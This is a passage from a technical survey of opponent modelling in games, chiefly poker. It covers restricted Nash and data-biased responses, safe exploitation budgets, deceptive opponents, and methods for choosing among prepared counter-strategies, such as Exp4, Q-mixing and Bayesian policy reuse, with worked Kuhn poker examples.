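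They typically watched each of seven poker programs play five million hands against a program that called or raised at random. They then estimated how often each of the seven took each action, grouping similar cards to keep the model manageable, and computed a best response to each estimate. Each response then played against all seven programs. The table gives some of the results in mbb/h. PsOpti4 and S1239 were attempts at equilibrium play, while A60 and A80 were failed attempts at exploitative play.

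| Policy | PsOpti4 | A60 | A80 | S1239 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −231 | −106 |
| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2170 | −701 | −359 |
| Best response to A80 | −312 | −557 | 1048 | −251 |
| Best response to S1239 | −20 | −89 | −42 | 106 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 36 | 93 | 41 | 70 |

Each response beat its intended opponent and lost to the other three. A60 is so weak that, against the right opponent, it loses nearly three times as much as it would by folding every hand. It still beat all six responses to the other programs.

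Small errors in the opponent model also reduce winnings. S1239 and another program, S1399, were produced by the same method and differed only in how long the method had run. The response to S1399 won 75 mbb/h from S1239, about 30% less than the response to S1239 did.

### Planning for a model that may be wrong

Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response, which uses a model of the opponent but allows for errors in it. The calculation has four steps:

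1. Choose a number p between 0 and 1 to represent confidence in the model.
2. Add a hidden draw before each hand. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise the opponent plays freely. The player doesn't see the result of the draw.
3. Find an equilibrium of this modified game.
4. Use the player's side of that equilibrium as the counter-strategy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the free opponent does whatever hurts the player most. The player's policy therefore maximises

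p × W + (1 − p) × M

where W is its average winnings against the model and M is its average winnings against a worst-case opponent. When p is 0, the result is an equilibrium policy. When p is 1, it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that for any p above 0, no policy that is at least as safe wins more against the model.

In Kuhn poker, the calculation for the second player needs only two numbers: how often to bluff with the jack after a pass, and how often to call a bet with the queen. If the model is the nit, the results in chips per hand are:

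| p | Bluff with jack | Call with queen | Against nit | Against maniac | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/18 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | always | 1/3 | 5/18 | −1/18 | 4/18 |
| Above 3/4 | always | never | 6/18 | −3/18 | 7/18 |

The middle policy, the restricted Nash response, bluffs as often as the best response but still calls with some queens. It wins 1/18 of a chip less from the nit than the best response does, and its exploitability is 3/18 lower. A player could also reach an exploitability of 4/18 by randomly choosing a policy before each hand, playing the best response with probability 4/7 and the equilibrium otherwise. That mixture would win only about 3.9/18 from the nit, compared with 5/18 for the restricted Nash response.

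In Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little of the winnings against the model could greatly reduce a policy's exploitability. They built a restricted Nash response to each of the seven programs, choosing p so that each response's exploitability was close to 100 mbb/h. The table shows these policies' average results, first against their intended opponents and then against the wrong ones.

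| Policies | All seven: right | All seven: wrong | Without A60 and A80: right | Without A60 and A80: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses | 563 | −141 | 145 | −21 |
| Restricted Nash responses | 207 | 45 | 115 | 63 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 64 | 64 | 63 | 63 |

Among the five more ordinary programs, a restricted Nash response chosen for the wrong opponent does almost as well as an equilibrium strategy. But three of the five are closely related, which makes a wrong choice less harmful.

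Whether best responses or restricted responses earn more depends on how often the agent identifies its opponent correctly. If all opponents and all mistakes are equally likely, best responses earn more across all seven programs once the agent is right about 34% of the time. Without A60 and A80, it has to be right about 73% of the time. A few very weak opponents can therefore make best responses look better, even if those responses do worse against most players.

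The restricted responses also worked better against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues made one portfolio of four best responses and another of four restricted Nash responses. They tested both against two competition programs that had not been used to build either portfolio. The agent with the restricted responses won more than an approximate equilibrium strategy did, while the agent with the best responses did poorly.

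### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single value of p treats the whole model as equally reliable, but a player sees some situations thousands of times and others never. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed that restricted Nash responses can fail for this reason. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the counter-strategies both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. They were overfitted to the model, in which the opponent always called in situations absent from the data.

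Even a million hands of the opponent playing against itself were of no use, because an opponent that avoids some situations provides no data about them, and the counter-strategy may lead there.

The data-biased response sets a separate p for each information set, according to the number of times n that the player has seen the opponent act there. One rule raises p in equal steps over the first ten observations. Another sets it to

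p = Pmax × n ÷ (s + n)

where Pmax is a ceiling on confidence and s controls how quickly confidence grows. If Pmax and s are both 1, p is 0 with no observations, 0.5 after one and 0.9 after nine. With no data, the calculation assumes a worst-case opponent at that point instead of guessing.

This second rule also has a Bayesian interpretation. A player who uses Dirichlet counts normally has to choose one prior. With Pmax at 1, the data-biased response instead gives the best worst-case result over all priors whose counts add up to at most s at each information set.

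Johanson and Bowling tested the method against an overly aggressive program that could lose at most 28 mbb/h. Rules that raised p gradually, or waited for ten observations, did not overfit. A rule that gave the model full weight after one observation did overfit, so the guesses about unseen situations were not the only problem. With 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the gains were very small, but the policies became only slightly more exploitable when Pmax was below 1.

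A match against a person may last only a few hundred hands, so a data-biased response learned from scratch would stay close to equilibrium throughout. The tests also revealed both players' cards after every hand, which ordinary poker does not do. The method is better suited to preparing policies from large records before play, as one later competition agent did for its portfolio.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

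Restricted and data-biased responses risk losing more than equilibrium play would. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without that risk over the match as a whole. They call an algorithm safe if its expected winnings average at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. They had earlier conjectured that no algorithm could depart from equilibrium and still be safe.

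The method depends on gifts, which are mistakes that give the player more than the value of the game even while the player follows an equilibrium policy. The agent adds up these gifts and risks no more than the total. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the update after each hand, which has the form

new budget = old budget + u(σ, τ) − v

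Here v is the value of the game, σ is the agent's policy in that hand, and u(σ, τ) is the agent's average winnings against τ. The policy τ takes the action the opponent took with the card they held, and otherwise plays as well as possible. The agent therefore counts only the mistake it has seen. It uses average rather than actual winnings, so a lucky hand does not increase the budget.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player uses the equilibrium policy with α = 1/3 and bets. The opponent folds and then shows a king. This policy bets a jack against a king in one hand in 18, and the fold turns a loss of 2 chips into a gain of 1, so the gift is worth 3/18 of a chip. Betting every hand would win the most from an opponent who always folds, but its exploitability is 5/18, so the player needs two such gifts before switching to it. If the opponent then correctly folds a jack, the budget falls by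 5/18 and the player returns to equilibrium. In a more gradual version, the player uses the best policy whose exploitability fits the current budget.

The first limit of this accounting is that the agent usually doesn't see the opponent's card after a fold. To keep the guarantee, it must assume the opponent held whichever card gives up the least by folding. In the Kuhn example, that card is a queen, and folding it gives up nothing against this equilibrium policy, so the agent records no gift. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much of an opponent's behaviour an agent can observe in these conditions without giving up the guarantee.

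Second, some weak opponents never give gifts. Equilibrium play earns only the value of the game against the Kuhn nit and maniac, so a fully safe agent can never build a budget against either. An agent has to accept some risk to profit from them.

*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) lets an agent learn to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy while limiting its total expected loss, compared with equilibrium play, to a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the match. When the agent sees only the results of its own choices, this requires an equilibrium policy that tries enough different actions.

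The budget method is hard to use in large games because it needs an exact equilibrium. No-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, and programs can only approximate its equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the agent's starting policy. This guarantee is weaker, because an agent whose starting policy could lose 50 mbb/h would be allowed to lose that much. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, similarly argue that the original standard is too strict, because even policies not meant to exploit anyone are exploitable in practice.

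### When the weakness is a trap

An opponent can pretend to be weak, wait for the player to adapt, and then exploit the new policy. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player can act like the nit without lowering their expected winnings, as long as the second player stays at equilibrium. Once the second player adopts the best response to the nit, the first player can switch to the best reply to that policy and gain 7/18 of a chip a hand over the value of the game until the second player notices. If the second player had chosen the more cautious restricted Nash response, the first player would gain only 4/18.

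An agent that risks only the gifts it has received would avoid this trap, because the nit gives none. To tempt such an agent, a deceiver must first give away at least as much, on average, as they could later win back.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested a different defence, in which the user sets a limit on exploitability. Their agent, CS-RNR, starts at equilibrium and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It acts on a difference from the equilibrium frequencies only when it is statistically confident that the difference exceeds a set margin, and then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. It computes restricted responses for several values of p, calculates each one's exploitability in the original game before playing it, and discards any that exceed the limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings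 but can't push its expected loss above the limit.

In Leduc hold'em, CS-RNR played with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand against an opponent that showed a serious weakness, then switched to the best reply once the agent had adapted. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while the same agent without a limit lost an average of 1.25, and more than 3 on some hands. Against an opponent that played the best reply from the start, the agent without a limit lost 1.79 chips a hand, while CS-RNR's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063.

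In these tests, CS-RNR's most exploitable policy could lose at most 0.069 chips a hand, below the limit of 0.15. A more successful deceiver could win up to that limit, or 120 chips over an 800-hand match. The limit applies to each hand separately, so losses can accumulate in a way that the gift method does not allow.

Li and Huang also compared several agents against 24 fixed opponents. The winnings below are in chips per hand above the value of the game, measured over the last fifth of the match.

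| Agent | Winnings | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Data-biased response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |

CS-RNR won 8% less than the half-and-half mixture, but its worst-case loss was 93% smaller. Most of this improvement comes from the type of response, since a fixed p of 0.5 did almost as well. But a fixed p does not keep the agent within the limit, and in another test the agent exceeded it at p = 0.7.

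CS-RNR won only 18% of what was available, partly because it adapts only after strong evidence. Twelve of the opponents deviated slightly from equilibrium in many places, and an 800-hand match was usually too short to confirm this. Even with a more sensitive detector, the agent adapted to only one of them in 800 hands and to seven in 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it won nothing from three opponents who would have lost at least 1.30 chips a hand to a best response, because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely.

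### Games too large to solve

CS-RNR checks each policy by searching the whole game, which takes a few milliseconds in Leduc but is impossible in full-sized no-limit poker. Computing each restricted response is also slow, and took Johanson and colleagues up to a day in a simplified version of Texas hold'em. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot sped up this calculation by sampling only the relevant parts of the game (*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, 2011).

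Another approach is to search only a few moves ahead during play. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) combines this with restricted Nash responses. The method uses the opponent model up to the depth limit. Beyond that, a neural network estimates the value each position would have if both players followed an equilibrium.

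Older methods made this assumption so that they could use one network for every opponent. Training a new network for each model would take a lot of computation, and would be impossible if the model changed after every hand. But the assumption prevents the agent from planning to profit from mistakes beyond the limit.

An agent that starts a search partway through a hand needs probabilities for the opponent's hidden cards, but a worst-case opponent may have reached this point with different cards from those the model predicts. Searches therefore add artificial choices, called a gadget, that let that opponent change their earlier play. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý found that existing gadgets did not keep restricted responses safe. Their own gadget does, but it must keep the path from the start of the game, so each search grows as the hand continues.

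In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) removed the assumption of equilibrium play. At the depth limit, each player chooses one policy from a small portfolio for the rest of the game, and the agent estimates the payoff of each combination. If the hidden draw has forced the opponent to follow the model, they keep following it beyond the limit. The agent can estimate these payoffs by simulating games to the end, without training a network for each opponent.

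In a tiny version of Battleships, each player hides a ship in one of four squares. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so hiding the ship there guarantees a win. The new method found this plan when its search covered just one future move by the opponent. The older method needed three, and with one or two it achieved only the value of the game, 0.25.

In Leduc, one opponent checked or folded throughout the first round, then bet or called throughout the second. Against this opponent, the older method won 1 chip a hand and the new one won 2.3. The player does better by reaching the second round, where this opponent puts in chips with any card. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the improvement was much smaller, from 2.475 to 2.536 chips. These Leduc results used p = 1, so they measure exploitation, not safety.

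The small portfolio also weakens the safety guarantee. In theory, the method produces an exact restricted Nash response if the portfolios contain every policy that could be worth playing. In one medium-sized version of Battleships, that would require about 10²⁵ policies. In Leduc, the player's portfolio had only two policies, one that checked and folded and one that bet and called, so the method could not produce an unexploitable policy at any setting of p.

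In a version of Battleships with more than 10⁵⁰ possible histories, the method correctly placed a ship in the corner that the opponent avoided. This shows that it can find an important weakness in the opponent's play in a large game, but the test did not measure how exploitable the method was.

### What fails with more than two players

The guarantees described above depend on the game being two-player and zero-sum. Ponsen and colleagues point out that equilibria in these games are interchangeable. If each player picks a policy from a different equilibrium, the pair still forms an equilibrium, and each policy keeps its worst-case guarantee. With three or more players, equilibrium policies have no such guarantee, and a combination of policies from different equilibria may not be an equilibrium.

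The gift method also fails with more than two players. In a heads-up hand, whatever one player gives away goes to the other. At a larger table, one opponent's bad call may help a third player and cost the agent money, so the agent can't safely add every opponent's mistake to its budget.

A restricted Nash response also loses its worst-case guarantee in three-player games. In a two-player game, a free opponent who maximises their own winnings also minimises the agent's. But when there are two opponents, one may earn more by taking chips from the other, so the free opponents in the modified game no longer represent the worst case.

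In games with more than two players, an agent can still calculate the least its policy would earn if everyone else worked against it. Jeary and Turrini suggest using this worst-case result for the starting policy as the floor, but they have not developed the method for these games. At a table of six, the floor would be what the starting policy earns when all five opponents cooperate against the agent, so it could be low enough to permit almost any policy.

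Similar problems arise when two players' interests only partly conflict. Damer and Gini propose a method for these games that balances the best response to a prediction against a guaranteed minimum payoff. The user sets a safety margin, which is how far below that minimum the agent's payoff may fall if the prediction is wrong.

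## How does an agent choose among prepared policies?

Routing means choosing which policy in a portfolio supplies the next action. A player can base this choice on a belief about the opponent, on the winnings each policy has earned so far, or on both. Robust responses reduce the loss from a wrong choice, but they earn more than equilibrium play only if the player usually chooses well.

### Acting on the most likely type

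Hard routing uses only the policy paired with the most likely type:

play π_k, where k = argmax β(θ)

Here β(θ) is the current probability of type θ, and π_θ is the policy prepared for it. Xia and colleagues' poker agent does this with predicted contexts.

Hard routing picks the counter to the most likely opponent and ignores how much a wrong guess would lose. Suppose a Kuhn poker player has one counter to a nit and another to a maniac. Averaged over both seats, each counter wins 1/4 of a chip a hand against its intended opponent. Against the other opponent, the counter to the nit loses 1/3 of a chip a hand and the counter to the maniac loses 1/6. If the player thinks the opponent is the nit with 55% probability, hard routing selects the counter to the nit, which loses 0.013 chips a hand on average, although the counter to the maniac would win 0.021.

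A player can allow for this by choosing the policy with the highest expected winnings:

play argmax Σ β(θ) × U(π, θ)

where U(π, θ) is the average winnings of policy π against type θ. With these two counters, the player should use the counter to the nit only when the probability of the nit is above 7/12, or about 58%.

The best choice may also be a compromise, such as the second player's reply when the nit and maniac are equally likely. These are the results from the second seat, in chips per hand:

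| Policy | Against nit | Against maniac | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter to nit | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/12 |
| Counter to maniac | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| One of the two counters at random | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Bluff every jack, call with every queen | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Equilibrium | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |

The compromise, which bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen, wins twice as much as either counter. Choosing a counter at random before each hand, with the beliefs as weights, wins only an average of what the two counters win. A player who selects whole policies can't choose the compromise if the portfolio contains only the two counters.

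### Mixing action values

A player can find it by mixing the values of actions instead of choosing between policies. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, call this method Q-mixing. For each opponent type, the agent first learns Q_θ(o, a), the return it can expect if it takes action a after observation o and then plays the best response to that type. During play, it weights these values by the probability ψ of each type and takes the action with the highest total:

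Q(o, a) = Σ ψ(θ | o) × Q_θ(o, a)

The table shows the calculation for the second player in Kuhn poker, if the nit and the maniac were equally likely before the hand.

| Situation | Action | Value against nit | Value against maniac | Probability of maniac | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, facing a bet | call | −2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Queen, facing a bet | fold | −1 | −1 | 2/3 | −1 |
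| Jack, after a pass | bet | 1 | −2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Jack, after a pass | pass | −1 | −1 | 1/2 | −1 |

The player calls with the queen and bluffs with the jack, which is the compromise policy.

The result is exact here because the second player acts only once in a hand. In longer games, Q-mixing is an approximation. Each Q_θ assumes that the agent will play the best response to opponent type θ from then on, but the agent may still be unsure of the type at its next decision. The mixed values are then too high, and they don't include any benefit from choosing an action that would reveal the type. Smith and colleagues describe a version that corrects this, but it needs an accurate model of the game and every opponent.

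Smith and colleagues tested Q-mixing in a game where two players with limited views gather apples and can temporarily remove each other from play. With three possible opponents, Q-mixing did better than a network trained directly against an even mixture of them, even when it never updated its initial beliefs. Adding a classifier to identify the opponent during play improved the results across different mixtures but made them much more variable. Smith and colleagues attribute the variability to misclassifications, which led to poor actions throughout an episode. Their classifier received only the current observation, so it had less evidence than a poker player who remembers earlier hands.

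### Training the choice on reward

Q-mixing needs a label for each training opponent. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a network called DRON that can learn without one. In its mixture-of-experts form, several expert networks estimate the value of each action, and a gating network decides how much weight each expert gets:

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a)

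The gating network calculates the weights wᵢ from features of the opponent's past behaviour, such as how often they have made each kind of move. The weights add up to 1. Training adjusts the experts and the gate together so that they predict returns accurately. The experts may specialise in different styles of opponent, but these styles need not match the types a person would name.

He et al. tested DRON in a simple soccer game, where the opponent chose at random before each game to play as an attacker or a defender. The table compares DRON with ordinary networks. The averages assume that both kinds of opponent are equally common.

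| Network | Against attacker | Against defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained against attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.689 |
| Ordinary, trained against defender | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.116 |
| Ordinary, trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| DRON, trained against both | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.678 |

DRON did better than the ordinary network trained against both opponents, and came close to the best result against each. But this soccer game is a weak test of routing. The network trained only against the attacker had a slightly higher average than DRON, although it never changed its policy, and even a perfect choice between the two specialists would have averaged only 0.70.

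Quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players race to answer, was a better test. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so waiting for more clues is worthwhile only if the opponent is slow. In tests using records of human players, DRON averaged 1.29 points a question, compared with 0.95 for an ordinary network. Against the slowest players, DRON averaged 0.56 and the ordinary network averaged −1.01. Training DRON's mixture-of-experts version to predict the opponent's type as well did not improve its average reward in either game.

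### Bayesian policy reuse

DRON learns its policies and its routing rule together. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, start with a finished library of policies and records of how each one performs against each type. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a policy, using the current belief and the records.
2. Play it for a whole episode.
3. Observe a signal σ, such as the return or the opponent's actions.
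4. Update the belief: β(θ) ∝ P(σ | θ, π) × β(θ).

One trial can provide evidence about every policy in the library. In Rosman and colleagues' example, a robot golfer has four clubs and three shots but can't measure the distance to the hole. After one shot, it can tell roughly how far the ball landed from the hole. By comparing this with its records from holes of known length, it can judge clubs it hasn't tried.

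They treat tasks as the same type if each policy's return differs by at most ε between them. Treating two slightly different nits as one type can then cost at most 2ε. (Rosman and colleagues give the limit as ε, but the returns of two policies can change in opposite directions.)

A player who always chooses the policy with the highest expected winnings may never learn enough to find a better one. Rosman and colleagues therefore consider several ways to explore:

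- Choose a policy at random in a small share of episodes.
- Use Thompson's response, which plays the best policy against a randomly drawn type.
- Choose the policy most likely to earn more than the highest average the agent currently expects.
- Subtract a penalty from each policy's expected winnings for the uncertainty that would remain after playing it.
- Add the value of what the agent would learn to the expected winnings.

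The last rule, called the knowledge gradient, maximises

Ũ(π) + (K − t) × ν(π)

where Ũ(π) is the policy's expected winnings in this episode, ν(π) is how much its result should improve the next choice, and K − t is the number of episodes left. Suppose a Kuhn player thinks the nit and maniac are equally likely. Without more information, the better counter wins 1/24 of a chip a hand over both seats. If the player knew the type, they would win 1/4, so the information is worth 5/24 of a chip a hand. A test that revealed the type for certain but cost half a chip would be worthwhile with at least three hands left.

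To calculate ν, the player must find the gain for each possible signal and then average the gains. Rosman and colleagues' formulas instead average the updated beliefs first. That average always equals the current belief, so, taken literally, their formula for ν gives zero for every policy. The formula for remaining uncertainty has the same problem.

*Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) applies Bayesian policy reuse to deep reinforcement learning. The agent chooses among policies by how likely each is to improve on the performance it currently expects.

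### Choosing by results alone

Implicit modelling tracks only how well each policy does, so choosing a policy becomes a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler must find the best machine while paying to try each one, and the player must similarly decide how often to try policies that don't look best.

UCB, a standard algorithm, adds a bonus to the estimated returns of policies it has tried less often and plays the policy with the highest total. Its guarantee assumes that each policy's average return never changes. A poker opponent can break this assumption by letting a policy win for a while and then adapting to it.

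Exp4 doesn't need that assumption. It plays a mixture of all the policies, with weights that depend on their estimated total winnings so far, G:

weight of policy k ∝ exp(η × G_k)

A larger η makes the weights respond faster. Bard and colleagues used Exp4 in their Texas hold'em agent, set η to 0.025 and kept every policy's weight at 2% or more.

The minimum weight lets the agent learn about all the policies from each hand, including those it is hardly using. Suppose that q is the probability of the agent's own actions in a hand under the mixture, and q_k is their probability under policy k. If the agent wins u, its estimate of what policy k would have won is

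u × q_k ÷ q

For example, suppose the second player in Kuhn poker mixes the two counters equally and faces a bet while holding the queen. The counter to the maniac always calls and the counter to the nit always folds, so the mixture calls half the time. If the player calls and wins 2 chips, the estimate is 2 × 1 ÷ 1/2 = 4 for the counter to the maniac and 0 for the counter to the nit. If the player folds, the estimates are 0 and −2, respectively. These estimates are correct on average over many hands but vary a lot from hand to hand. If the counter to the maniac had no weight, the player would never call and could not estimate what calling would win.

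Bard and colleagues reduced this variation by considering other ways the hand could have gone. An agent that called knows exactly what it would have lost by folding. The opponent can't see the agent's cards, so it would have acted the same way if the agent had held different ones. The agent can therefore estimate what each policy would have won with every hand it might have been dealt. These estimates are much less noisy, but they are slightly biased when the opponent's cards stay hidden, because the agent doesn't know which cards to rule out.

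### Thirteen opponents and four responses

Bard and colleagues built their portfolio from records of 13 programs in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each and all the cards visible. They computed a data-biased response to each program and adjusted each response until its exploitability was about 100 mbb/h. They measured exploitability in a simplified version of the game, so an opponent in the full game might be able to win more.

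The same calculation also produced an imitation of each program. Bard and colleagues used these to choose a smaller portfolio. They scored a set of responses S by what an oracle would win if it always used the best response in the set against each imitation j:

V(S) = Σⱼ max u(k, j), with the maximum over the responses k in S

They started with an empty set and repeatedly added the response that raised this score most, stopping at four. Each addition raises the score by less as the set grows. For scores with this property, this method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible for a set of that size.

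The agents then played 3,000-hand matches. The table gives their winnings in mbb/h against the four imitations that matched the small portfolio and against all 13.

| Agent | Four imitations | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 368.7 | 174.3 |
| Best single response of the four | 606.3 | not reported |
| One response to the pooled records of the four | 682.6 | 275.4 |
| UCB with four responses | 680.4 | 274.9 |
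| Exp4 with thirteen responses | 660.0 | 290.1 |
| Exp4 with four responses | 732.5 | 292.9 |

Exp4 with four responses did best in both tests, although its lead over the larger portfolio against all 13 opponents is too small to be meaningful. A single fixed response to the pooled records earned most of the same advantage over equilibrium play, about 86% of it against the four imitations and 85% against all 13. Adaptation added the rest, which was 49.9 mbb/h in the first test and 17.5 in the second.

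The comparison between Exp4 and UCB does not separate the effect of how each algorithm chooses policies from the effect of how the policies' winnings are estimated. UCB plays one policy at a time, so Bard and colleagues could not use the method used with Exp4 to estimate the winnings of the policies it was not playing without risking bias.

They also replayed the 2011 competition with their new agent in place of their original entry, which had finished third with 224 mbb/h. With four responses, the agent won 317 mbb/h and the runner-up, Calamari, won 277. With thirteen, the agent won 290 and Calamari 275, a lead within the margin of error. The agent had no records from 2011, so this was a better test of how it played against unfamiliar opponents. But not all of them were completely new, since four 2011 entries had the same names as programs in the 2010 records.

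### Why a larger portfolio can earn less

The larger portfolio contained all four of the smaller one's responses, so an oracle could never do worse with it. An agent that has to learn which response is best can still do worse, because it plays more hands with the other responses.

Because of the minimum weight, each of the other responses gets at least 2% of the weight even when the agent has found the best one. Together they take at least 6% when there are four responses in total, and 24% when there are thirteen. More responses also give the agent more chances to favour one that has done well only by luck. Against all 13 imitations, these effects roughly cancelled the benefit of having a response made for each opponent.

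The best portfolio size therefore depends on how long the match is and how quickly the agent can tell the policies apart. The oracle score V doesn't account for either, so it can rank portfolios of the same size but can't be used to decide when to stop adding responses.

*Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games* (Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) studies a related problem, in which the portfolio contains strategies for the opponent. The player finds an equilibrium assuming that the opponent will only use or mix these strategies. A portfolio is better if the resulting policy loses less, relative to a true equilibrium, when the opponent can play any strategy. Some depth-limited searches rely on such a portfolio.

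Drabent and colleagues prove that finding the best portfolio of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large game. They also show that some natural shortcuts can fail badly, such as including only the strategies that the opponent uses at equilibrium. The entries in the game below are the player's winnings.

| Player's choice | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
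|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At equilibrium, the opponent always plays C. If the portfolio contains only C, the player's three choices appear equally good, so the player may choose Z. If the opponent then plays A or B, the player gets zero, whereas an even mixture of X and Y would have guaranteed 0.5.

Adding strategies one at a time can also fail, because in some games every possible addition to a portfolio makes it worse. The guarantee for Bard and colleagues' method still holds, because they score a portfolio against a fixed list of opponents and assume an oracle that can ignore any unhelpful response, while Drabent and colleagues measure the loss to an opponent who can use strategies outside the portfolio.

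Some games have no good small portfolio. Suppose the player hides in one of n squares and loses a point if the opponent searches there. If the opponent's portfolio never searches one of the squares, the player will hide in it every time, and an unrestricted opponent will always find them.

Drabent and colleagues' own method looks for k strategies that can closely replace all the others. Suppose that for every opponent strategy, some mixture from the portfolio does at most ε worse, whatever the player does. Then the player loses at most ε by relying on the portfolio. In Kuhn poker and two other small games, portfolios of mixed strategies chosen this way matched or beat the best portfolio of pure strategies. The performance of the other methods depended heavily on the game. The calculation is too slow for large games, and the results do not directly cover portfolios of counter-strategies.

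### Programs that weigh many predictors

A large portfolio is less of a drawback when the player can check every member after every round. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write programs for repeated games. At each stage, the model receives information about the best programs so far and writes a new one to beat them. One program for rock-paper-scissors contains 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. Some look for repeating sequences, some look for reactions to the player's last move, and some assume that the opponent is trying to predict the player.

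After each throw, the program multiplies every predictor's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if its prediction was right. It then weights each predictor's guess at the opponent's next move by the fifth power of that predictor's score, and plays the move that beats the one with the highest total weight.

Raising each score to the fifth power stops the many poor predictors from outvoting a good one. Over a long match, a predictor that is right half the time scores about 1.5 times as much as one that is right a third of the time, the chance rate, but its vote counts 7.6 times as much. A predictor that is always right has 243 times the weight of one at chance.

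The program won an average of 238 more throws than it lost in 1,000-throw matches against 43 programs from past competitions. Hennes and colleagues estimate that it would have finished between second and third in the competition. But they chose it because it performed best against these same opponents, and programs produced with the same settings averaged only 168.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's throw shows whether each predictor was right and what every move would have earned. Poker doesn't allow this direct check, because cards are hidden and the player doesn't see how the opponent would have answered a different bet.

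For repeated Leduc hold'em, the language model's best program used an explicit opponent model, which counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each situation, and then estimated the value of each action. The final mixture of programs from the strongest version of the method won 110 chips per 100 hands against an opponent who always calls, while equilibrium play won 62. Against an opponent who folds whenever possible, the mixture won 42 and equilibrium play won 57. A best response to a similar folding opponent used by Murgoci and colleagues wins about 109.

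### Falling back on a cautious policy

The routing rules above can include equilibrium play, or another cautious policy, as an option. Suppose a counter-strategy wins G more than the cautious policy if the player has identified the type correctly, and L less if they have not. The counter is the better choice when

β(θ) > L ÷ (G + L)

In Kuhn poker, this gives the earlier threshold of 4/7 for the counter to the nit, and 2/5 for the counter to the maniac. Because these add up to less than 1, at least one counter always has a higher expected payoff than equilibrium play. If the opponent is one of the two types and the player's beliefs are accurate, the player never needs the cautious policy.

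A threshold is mainly useful when the beliefs are wrong, but it may not help even then. In the earlier example, a player in the first seat became convinced that an opponent midway between a nit and a maniac was a nit. No threshold below 100% would have stopped the player from using the counter to a nit.

The player could still detect the mistake from their results. In that example, the player expects to win 1/6 of a chip a hand but loses 1/6 of a chip on average. The winnings from a single hand have a standard deviation of about 1.4 chips, so the shortfall reaches two standard errors after about 70 hands. A player who compares actual with expected winnings could then return to equilibrium, even if the posterior still strongly favoured the nit.

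In *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*, Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) present GSCU, an agent that represents each opponent's policy as a list of numbers instead of assigning it to a type. They train a single network to respond to any such list, so the agent can handle an opponent who falls between familiar styles. During play, the agent updates its belief about the list and calculates a greedy policy meant to exploit the opponent as currently understood. A bandit algorithm then chooses between this policy and a fixed conservative one.

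If the greedy policy keeps earning less, the bandit uses it less often, whatever the agent believes about the opponent. Despite GSCU's name, the agent therefore doesn't have to decide whether it is sure. The bandit has only two options however many opponents the network trained against, so it avoids much of the extra learning that a large portfolio requires. Fu and colleagues show that GSCU has a better regret guarantee than an agent that always uses either policy. *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies*, by Zhu, Du and colleagues, also combines learned representations of opponents with a bandit algorithm, for opponents who change between policies that the agent only partly knows.

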